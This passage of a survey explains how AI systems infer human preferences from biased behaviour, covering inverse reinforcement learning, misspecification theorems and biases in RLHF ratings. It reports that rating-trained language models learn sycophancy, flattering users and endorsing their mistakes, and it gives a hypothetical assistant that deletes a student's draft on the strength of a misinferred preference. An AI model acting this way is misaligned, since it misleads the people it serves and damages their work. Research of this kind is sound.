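These models choose from a list of goals the designer wrote, but real goals are more varied. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for robots that infers the goal as a short computer program, which can include subgoals, a required order and limits on where things may go. The system accounts for limited planning in both the choice of steps and the movements that carry them out. In another recent extension, Banerjee and colleagues estimate biases in what people notice, building on evidence that learned habits and visual attention affect the simplified picture of a task that people use to plan.

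### False beliefs about how things work

A person can also plan well with the wrong idea of what their actions do. A driver who underestimates inertia will brake too late, and a learner that assumes the driver understands the car might conclude that the driver wanted to skid. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first infer the mistaken beliefs by watching the person attempt tasks with known goals and looking for beliefs under which those attempts would have been nearly optimal. They then hold the beliefs fixed and infer the person's goals in new tasks.

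A learner needs to watch a person do more than one known task to infer what the person believes their actions do. If the person is always trying to reach the same square on a grid, the learner can explain any move by supposing that the person thinks every button leads there. Watching the person aim for several squares rules this out, because no button could lead to all of them.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person moving around a grid of 49 squares with mixed-up buttons, so that "left" might move them down. Standard IRL failed to recover the person's rewards, but succeeded once it used the beliefs inferred from the known tasks. A method that tried to infer beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the method that inferred beliefs first. They connect this difficulty to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their own method avoids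 the problem because it is given the rewards for the first set of tasks.

They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players tended to crash, as if they thought gravity was weaker than it was, and their moves made more sense for a slower version of the game. An assistant used this finding to predict where each player expected a button press to take the craft, then chose the thruster that would take it there. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with the assistant and 2.75 without it when asked whether the game carried out their intended actions.

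For each new player, the assistant used beliefs inferred from earlier players' unassisted games, so at least some of the mistaken beliefs were common to the group. But the study tested whether a model of those beliefs could help people control the craft, not whether a learner could use the model to discover what a real person values.

### When a simpler model works better

A more accurate model of the bias is not always more useful. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, consider an app that reminds people to do physical therapy when they might otherwise watch television. Planning with hyperbolic discounting is slow to compute, so they ask whether the app could treat a hyperbolic person as an exponential one, who discounts by the same factor γ at every step. They propose γ = 1/(1 + k). Both models then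 give the same weight to an outcome one step away, but the exponential model gives less weight to later outcomes.

Suppose k is 1, the therapy is worth 1 after two steps and the television is worth 0.3 now. The hyperbolic person values the therapy at 1/3, so they choose it without a reminder. The exponential model, with γ = 0.5, gives the therapy a value of only 0.25, so the app sends a needless reminder. Moore and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an app using this γ never misses a necessary reminder if it also treats a reminder as making the person fully far-sighted.

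They then simulated people in 1,000 small random worlds. When the app was given a correct description of how the world worked, the hyperbolic model did about as well as possible. When the app had to learn this from experience, the exponential model did better, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically and the app was given their k. The hyperbolic model predicted how people valued their options more accurately, but its errors caused the app to miss more of the reminders people needed.

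Moore and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen γ would also work for inferring rewards. Their simulated people never changed their minds along the way, but the walker who sets out for the café and ends up with donuts does. No value of γ produces such a reversal, so a learner that assumes exponential discounting would have to attribute the walk to random error, and could easily infer a preference for donuts.

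## Learning the bias from data

To build a bias into the model, a designer has to know which bias is at work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A learner that accounts for this bias could infer that the student wanted to finish on time, but one that allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

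Assuming the wrong bias can also do damage. A learner that attributed the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft to let the student write it again.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could avoid such guesses by learning the planner from behaviour, along with the rewards.

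### What the learner still has to assume

Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so the learner needs assumptions that the data cannot supply. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Suppose the student always started coursework two weeks before a known deadline and took four weeks to finish it. The student then works on a project from 1 March to 29 March, and the learner has no data on when the student wanted it done. If the student planned as before, they were aiming for 15 March.

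Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It also does not rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person always takes the worst action for the opposite reward function. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the learner knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

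It is hard to know someone's rewards exactly. In a podcast interview with Shah, Daniel Filan mentioned a method used in economics experiments, paying people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility, twice the chance of a prize is worth exactly twice as much. But the method fails for someone who distorts probabilities. Under the prospect theory formula, a 2% chance counts only about one and a half times as much as a 1% chance. The researcher would already need to know about this bias to work out what the tickets were worth to that person.

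### Training the planner

The planner in these experiments is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each move from each square. Its layers imitate the repeated calculation an ideal planner uses to compute the value of each situation. Training adjusts the network in small steps until its predicted moves match the person's. The same procedure can adjust the rewards while the network stays fixed, or both together.

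The known-rewards algorithm has two steps:

1. In the tasks with known rewards, keep the rewards fixed and adjust the planner to match the person's behaviour.
2. In the other tasks, keep the planner fixed and adjust the rewards to match the behaviour.

The near-optimal algorithm has three:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, compute the best behaviour for each, and train the planner to reproduce it.
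2. Keep this planner fixed and find the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in every task.
3. Starting from there, adjust the planner and the rewards together.

The last step doesn't force the planner to stay close to optimal, so the algorithm relies on training to settle near its starting point. Shah agreed with Filan that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would probably be easier to control.

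### Results with simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. They simulated an optimal planner and five biased ones: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would work as intended, and one that underestimated it. They also simulated a version of each with Boltzmann noise, making twelve kinds of planner.

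Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. The known-rewards algorithm was given the rewards for 7,000 of these and inferred the rest. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann choice, then used it unchanged to infer rewards. The last two columns of the table average their results over the biased people only.

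| Method | All twelve | Biased, no noise | Biased, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0% | 86.4% | 55.1% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Learn planner, known rewards | 89.5% | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Learn planner, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| Learn planner, no near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner gave the best average scores, but mostly because it worked whether or not people's choices were noisy. When biased people chose without noise, assuming they were optimal worked just as well. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because the score depends mainly on finding the most valuable square, and a biased person who eventually gets there reveals where it is.

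Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the known-rewards algorithm scored about 99%, while assuming Boltzmann choice gave about 76%. The near-optimal algorithm also scored about 76%, so this gain depended on knowing some of the rewards.

Without either of the further assumptions, the learner scored about zero. An agent pursuing a random reward function would have scored about the same, since the grids had similar amounts of reward and penalty.

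The network itself also lowered the scores. When the person was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planner gave a score of 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards algorithm and 88.5% for the near-optimal one. The exact planner also beat both algorithms on each of the five biased people who chose without noise, although it made no allowance for their biases. But it scored only 8.7% when an otherwise optimal person chose with Boltzmann noise, so it would be a risky default. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and that for the foreseeable future designers will need to combine flexible learning with knowledge of particular biases.

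These tests used only simulated people, so the assumptions were true by design. Each simulated person planned in the same way on every grid, and most were close to optimal. No real person could supply complete policies for thousands of tasks, let alone thousands with known rewards. The scores therefore indicate how well the algorithms work if the assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real people.

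### Better predictions, worse values

Shah and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted people's moves on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the optimal person.

| Method | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learn planner, no near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn planner, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn planner, known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
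| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted best was almost useless for finding out what the person wanted, and the most useful method predicted worst. This is partly because several moves are often equally good, so even someone who knows exactly where a walker is heading may not know which way they will turn first. More importantly, a prediction tests the planner and the rewards only in combination, so a network that can adjust both can predict well with rewards that mean nothing on their own.

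### Ten thousand gambles

Researchers have collected enough data on choices between gambles to train networks on real people's decisions. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) gathered choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They then trained a series of networks, some of which had to follow the structure of an existing theory. The table gives the share of new pairs for which each network correctly predicted the more popular gamble.

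| Model | What it learns from the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each amount of money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of each, and when people use them | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any rule that links the two gambles to the choice | 84.81% |

The networks learned from the data much of what psychologists had proposed. The expected-utility network learned on its own that each additional dollar matters less to people and that they treat losses differently from gains. The prospect-theory network learned to overweight small probabilities, though much less than earlier studies had suggested. Handwritten theories did better than the networks when data was scarce, but the networks did better as the amount of data grew.

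The most accurate network is the least helpful for learning values because it never assigns a value to a gamble by itself. It takes in both gambles at once and returns the probability of choosing one of them. Allowing each gamble to affect how people saw the other produced the largest single improvement in prediction, but an assistant using this network to find the best gamble for someone would have no value to maximise.

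The mixture of theories contains two sets of values. One of its utility functions treats gains and losses symmetrically, and the other is loss averse. One of its weighting functions leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other inflates small ones. A coin toss that wins $100 or loses $50 is worth taking with symmetric utilities and accurate probabilities, but not with textbook loss aversion. The model can estimate which set better describes people's choices in a given problem, but a person has to decide whether the loss aversion is a fear worth respecting or a mistake. Peterson and colleagues write that turning their description of choice into a standard for good choice will need human ingenuity.

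### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from gambles to 160 psychology experiments, including tests of memory, learning and planning. They wrote out each session in ordinary language, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

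For people whose data it had not seen, Centaur gave their actual choices an average probability of 64% (a geometric mean, equivalent to an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44). Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 57%, and Llama before the extra training averaged 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better on some new tasks, such as a game with three options when the most similar training games had two.

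Critics questioned how Centaur makes these predictions. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's past choices. Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed the instructions would have answered "J" every time, but Centaur still predicted the original human choices better than the specialised models did. Its predictions became less accurate, so it had been making some use of the original instructions.

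In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur play games without a person's earlier choices to guide it. In one game, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. People notice the swap within several rounds. In some runs, Centaur never changed its choice.

A model can predict this game well without any information about what players want. If someone switches once in 100 rounds, the rule "they will do the same again" is right 98 times out of 99, whether they are trying to win or lose.

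Later work partly answers the criticism that the models rely on shortcuts. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them worse than chance, so past choices alone could not explain their accuracy. Models with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters matched it on new people in familiar experiments, but larger models were clearly better on new experiments.

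*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) objects that Centaur contains no account of the mental processes behind a choice, and could probably learn to predict any data with regular patterns, including behaviour that no human mind would produce. Better accuracy would not answer this objection. Even a perfect version would be like the table that Christiano imagined, because it would predict both the smoker's evening cigarette and the regret the next morning without marking either as the mistake.

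Such a model can still help researchers build an explicit planner. Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used a language model to generate the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model fitted the data as well as Centaur. A designer could read that formula and decide which parts to treat as errors.

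### From predictions to preferences

Some recent projects try to extract preferences from large predictive models. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) uses a pretrained network to represent each decision, then learns a utility function over the options, with random variation added. The utilities rank the options that people faced, but comparing people's welfare on new menus requires the further assumption that the network's representation stays stable. In one extension, present bias and loss aversion would appear as features of the utility function. A system that took this function as the person's values would try to satisfy the biases too. In the gym example, it would score a session at −0.4 instead of 2.

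Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, instead describe the inferred preferences in plain language and let people correct them. In experiments on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, these edits made the model better at predicting unseen choices. This is a promising way to catch the learner's errors, but predictive accuracy is the wrong test for an edit that corrects the person's own errors. If a smoker deleted "enjoys cigarettes in the evening" because they wanted to quit, the model would become worse at predicting whether they smoke in the evening, even though it would represent their wishes better.

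The problem can remain even when researchers come close to knowing the true preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studied language models that researchers had instructed to have particular priorities. A model that inferred preferences and decision flaws together generally predicted new choices better than one that assumed the subjects chose optimally under their instructed priorities. However, the inferred preferences differed from the instructed ones. The better predictions do not show whether the subjects failed to turn their instructions into choices as intended, the tasks did not distinguish well between different priorities, or the assumed model of choice was wrong.

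Brain measurements would not remove the need for judgement either. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) argues that they can inform claims about what is good for someone only when combined with a model of how that person decides and a separately defended standard for what counts as better.

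## How accurate the model of the person must be

No designer will ever have an exact model of how a person chooses, whether the model comes from psychology or from data. The mismatch between the model and the person is called misspecification. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate inferences about the person's values. Misspecification may be manageable if it does, but may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred values.

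Two groups of researchers have proved theorems about how accurate the model of the person must be, and they drew opposite conclusions. The theorems rest on different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other.

### A tiny bias that does great damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, consider a learner that picks the reward function under which its model of the person makes the observed choices most probable. They prove that even if the person differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, the squared error in the inferred values can be more than half the largest possible. The theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel.

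One example works like a dial that a person can set anywhere from 0 to 1. The person's taste, θ, is near 0 if they prefer low settings and near 1 if they prefer high ones. The learner sees a single choice, a setting of 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 have a bias that makes settings within a trillionth of 1 a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts. Fewer than one in a thousand of their choices fall in that range, so the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. Yet 1 is among their most likely settings, and a learner that sees them choose it wrongly infers that they prefer high settings.

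Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to favour exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe and not affect very similar ones.

### When the error has a limit

Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which requires a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of the probability of a choice against the value we are trying to infer, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. In their example, making chocolate more valuable to someone who already prefers it to vanilla should never make them switch to vanilla.

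The two-option Boltzmann formula meets the condition if the possible values lie within a fixed range, but some other reasonable behaviour does not. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A learner therefore cannot infer from someone going up whether the reward is low or high.

When both the person and the model meet the condition,

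expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions, given the person's true values and averaged over the situations they encounter. A smaller D means a tighter limit on the error.

If the person who values a gym session at 2 has a present-bias factor b of 0.95, the session feels worth 1.6 and they go 83% of the time. A model without present bias predicts 88%, so D is about 0.01. If the value is known to lie between −3 and 3, c is about 0.036, and the theorem limits the error to about 0.76. The learner infers a value of 1.6, so the actual error is 0.4. If b is 0.7, however, D rises to 0.65, and the limit is larger than any error possible within that range, so it is uninformative.

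Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D when the model has the wrong discount factor or the person has false beliefs about what their actions do. These limits shrink in proportion to the mistake, but they can be very loose for patient people. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the limit on D is 400, while a D of 0.65 was already enough to make the guarantee useless in the gym example. The reasons for optimism in practice therefore come mainly from experiments.

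### Tests with simulated and real people

The team simulated people moving around three small maps. Each map had a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava that trapped anyone who touched it. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the learner had to infer the value of the goal while assuming they had neither bias. On all three maps, small values of D went with small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally as D increased.

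The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

For a test with real behaviour, researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate the group. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that blended near-optimal play with the imitation policy. The more closely the model matched the players, the more accurately the learner located the landing pad, and no small error in the model led to a large error in the pad's inferred location.

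These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. First, the learner had to find only one unknown number each time, which left few ways to go wrong. Second, blending a model with the correct answer always improves the model, whereas a psychologist who refines a model may fix one mistake and leave another that had been offsetting it.

### When are two sets of values close?

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring the error as the numerical distance between rewards. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change the person's preferences. A reward of 0.01 for choosing chocolate is numerically close to −0.01, but the two express opposite preferences.

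They instead count two reward functions as close if they rank policies in nearly the same order. To calculate the distance, they remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking, rescale the rest to a standard size, and halve the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical, and 1 means they are exactly opposite. Most pairs, including unrelated reward functions, are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that a system optimising one reward function will not lose much of the reward at stake under the other.

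By this measure, no continuous behavioural model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. A model is continuous if a slight change in values produces only a slight change in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. With β = 1, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla by 0.01 chooses chocolate 50.25% of the time, while someone who prefers vanilla by 0.01 chooses chocolate 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

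Both people are almost indifferent, so neither would mind the mistake much. Skalse and Abate's distance does not reflect this, because it rescales every preference to the same size. They also show that excluding reward functions with small numbers does not help, since someone might get 10 from the other flavour and 10.01 from chocolate. Knowing that the person has a clear preference would help. If one flavour must be better by at least 1, the person chooses chocolate either at least 73% or at most 27% of the time, so an error of half a point could not make one preference look like the other.

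### A slightly wrong discount factor

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when a learner with a wrong model of the person would still rank policies exactly right. They found that the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β and no other error. If the learner only has to identify the best policy, the model also works for anyone who takes the best action most often and each of the others occasionally. That covers many kinds of random error, but not a present-biased person who usually skips a worthwhile gym session.

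Skalse and Abate also proved in 2023 that the learner is guaranteed to get the right answer only if it has exactly the right discount factor. In 2024 they showed that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead the learner to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. They had presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking.

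A version of the example in the paper's appendix shows why. A walker can go straight home, which is worth 0, or climb a hill and see the view one step later. The walker enjoys the climb, which is worth 1, and does not care about the view. With β = 1, the walker therefore climbs the hill 73% of the time. The walker's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.92. The table shows three reward functions that the learner might infer.

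| Reward for the climb | Reward for the view | Total at 0.92 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −91 | 100 | 1 | −1 |
| 93 | −100 | 1 | 3 |

All three reward functions fit the observed behaviour equally well at a factor of 0.92. If the learner concludes that the walker hates the climb but loves the view, an assistant that plans with the correct factor of 0.90 will send the walker straight home. If the learner had assumed 0.90 from the start, the ambiguity would have been harmless, because every reward function that fitted the behaviour would have made the hill worth 1 at that factor.

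A smaller error can do the same damage if the rewards are larger. With an assumed factor of 0.9002, a climb worth −9,001 and a view worth 10,000 also fit the behaviour, but they total −1 at the actual factor of 0.90.

An assistant that kept using 0.92 would still recommend the hill, because its two errors would cancel out. That does not help if the person's impatience is itself a mistake. Suppose another walker values the climb at −91 and the view at 100, and would be better off discounting at 0.92 than at 0.90. They usually go home, so a learner that assumes 0.92 infers that the hill is worth −1 to them, when at that discount it is actually worth 1. The learner has made the same mistake as the one that inferred a dislike of exercise from skipped gym sessions.

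Such large opposing rewards would be unusual on an afternoon walk, but studying for a degree or starting a business can require large sacrifices now for large benefits later. In these cases, a small error in estimating someone's patience could matter a great deal.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

The same problem arises if the learner is wrong about how actions change the world. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person on a slippery grid who tries to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a learner that believes the grid is slippery cannot tell them apart. If the grid is not slippery and the person always moves where they intend, the first function rewards going right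 and the second penalises it.

Here too, a smaller error requires more extreme rewards to do the same damage. If the learner believed that slips happened only 1% of the time, the reward for a slip would have to be 199 to hide the same reversal.

An error in β alone is harmless because it multiplies every inferred value by the same amount, which doesn't change their ranking. This holds only if the person follows the Boltzmann pattern and the learner has unlimited data.

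### When the model of the bias is correct

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by modelling present bias exactly. In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate assume that the learner has an exact model of how the person discounts the future, including whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute. A resolute person sticks to their original plan even when they no longer feel like it. The aim is to work out what the person should do under a different form of discounting, such as a consistent exponential one.

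They prove that, in nearly every environment where each task must end, the person's behaviour leaves the reward function too ambiguous for this. The only exception is when both forms of discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives the view from the hill half its value, so a climb worth 1 with a view worth 0 produces the same behaviour as a climb worth 51 with a view worth −100. At a discount factor of 0.90, the hill is worth 1 in the first case and −39 in the second.

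This is a serious obstacle for designers who model present bias to correct for it. The learner in the gym example avoided it only because it had both the cost of a session and a record of advance choices. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the learner assumes the wrong form of non-exponential discounting.

### Why the theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to the walker on the hill. The reward functions in the table all predict the same behaviour, so the probability of a choice stays constant as we move from one to another. The curve is flat in that direction, so c is 0 and the theorem sets no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has shown strong log-concavity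 to be typical.

The two groups also want different guarantees. Hong and colleagues limit the average error over the data that a person with given values would produce. Skalse and Abate require a small error for every possible reward function, so a single counterexample makes a model fail. They accept that the error could still be small for most reward functions. A learner that preferred small rewards, for instance, would correctly infer that the walker likes the climb.

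The harm done by an error in the model also depends on which rewards are possible. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may disappear when the designer can rule out enough reward functions. For example, the wrong discount factor would do no harm if only the climb could carry a reward. Very small errors do damage only when rewards take extreme values, which Hong and colleagues exclude by assuming that rewards cannot exceed a known maximum.

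I don't expect a general theorem to settle whether reward learning is fragile, because the answer depends on what the designer already knows about the person.

### What a designer can do

Watching people in more than one environment can help here too. Suppose that on some days the walker has to wait at the top for fog to clear, so the view comes a step later. If they climb the hill just as often on those days, the view must be worth nothing to them, whichever discount factor the learner assumes.

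Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing which environments to use for demonstrations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It first tries each environment, then picks those that should reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward function. If the person is not optimal or the assumed β is wrong, the method's guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far the person falls short of the optimum.

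This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results, but it requires more knowledge. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights, and the designer must know how each environment works. Researchers in a robotics lab can change an object's friction and ask for another demonstration, but they can't have a person repeat a career under different conditions.

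*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work by both groups as evidence that reward learning is brittle. It proposes training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without anyone having to write down a model of the person. The training still requires tasks where the rewards are already known.

Skalse and Abate advise designers to examine inferred reward functions carefully, combine behaviour with other evidence, and use planning methods that allow for errors in the reward function. Their theorems also suggest that measuring a constant β precisely matters less than finding out how patient people are and what they think their actions will do. Reliable facts about costs, or limits on how large a value can be, may help more than refining the model further.

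A designer can then vary the uncertain parts of the model and see whether the recommendation changes. In the gym example, the same-day choices imply that b × benefit = 5.6. If a session has a known cost of 6, exercise is worthwhile for this person whenever b is below 5.6/6, or about 0.93. An assistant should recommend exercise whether b is 0.6 or 0.8, so it does not need to know which is correct. But the estimates of b from students, 0.97 for money and 0.89 for work, fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the assistant would need to find out which is closer to this person's b for exercise.

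## Biases in the human ratings that train language models

The Bradley–Terry formula behind most reward models allows for raters who make random mistakes, but not for raters who share a bias. If raters favour answers that sound confident, the reward model scores confidence as part of quality, and developers train the language model to maximise that score.

### What raters reward besides quality

Raters can miss mistakes in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked each answer for factual errors after being told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers also checked a subset. The table leaves out answers in which the model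 refused the request.

| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most errors there. Hiring more crowdworkers would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. The researchers accept that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but this bias is unlikely to explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

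In a separate test, other crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

Raters also tend to like answers that agree with the user. Models trained on their ratings can learn to flatter people or endorse their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature changed the probability that the human rater preferred an answer. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers when everything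 else was equal.

In a second test, crowdworkers without internet access compared two replies to someone who had stated a common misconception, one that agreed convincingly and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was tough because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 agreeing replies. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, and people may find it harder to reject a reply that supports their own.

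Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, report a preference for familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and measured how probable each text was under a language model that had not yet been trained on ratings. They then fitted the formula

rating = true quality + α × log(probability of the text)

The estimate of α was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero, so raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. This preference is less clearly a bias. Psychologists have found that people like familiar things and readily believe text that is easy to read, which could explain the preference, but a conventional answer may also be clearer. Matching the answers on correctness does not distinguish between these explanations.

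Lambert adds that raters can put too much weight on the beginning of an answer, its length or its formatting. Developers can detect and correct the length and formatting biases more easily than sycophancy. Ordinary users may have other biases, such as favouring faster replies, according to *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's public site for comparing chatbots.

### How the question changes the rating

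Hosking and colleagues also asked the crowdworkers who had checked for errors to give an overall score. Their scores depended more on the errors than did the scores of people who had not been told to look for any. A developer can therefore change what "overall quality" means to raters by asking another question first.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that developers who collect ratings are conducting a survey but fall short of survey researchers' standards. Developers choose the raters, tell them in advance what counts as a good answer, and filter out or merge their disagreements. A survey researcher would ask whom the raters represent and whether the question measures what it is supposed to. The paper bases part of its case on OpenAI's public documents since 2017, and concludes that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge the results.

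Questions for raters can also be designed to suit the algorithm. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the assumption that people judge clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each with the assumption that they judge how close each decision was to the best available. Suppose one clip shows a van taking the best route through an area with high tolls, and another shows a van dawdling in an area with no tolls. The second van may have the higher total reward even though the first made better decisions.

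In three human studies, the researchers made people's choices fit a chosen assumption more closely by showing them the relevant quantities, training them, or rewording the question. Showing the quantities requires a known reward function, which developers do not have for chatbot answers, but training and rewording could be useful outside the laboratory.

Raters' expectations about the system can also affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly would prefer the short road, while one who expects it to swerve would prefer the long road. In the paper's model, raters value each action by what they expect the car to do afterwards, which may differ from what it actually does.

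Dandekar and colleagues simulated how a rater's mistaken expectations affect an agent on a small grid with cliffs. An agent that never moved at random earned an average of 7.9 when the simulated rater knew this, but 3.5 when the rater thought half of its moves were random. When half of its moves really were random, it earned −7.4 with an accurate rater and −8.5 with one who thought none were. But when 10% of its moves were random, the agent did better with a rater who thought none were than with an accurate one.

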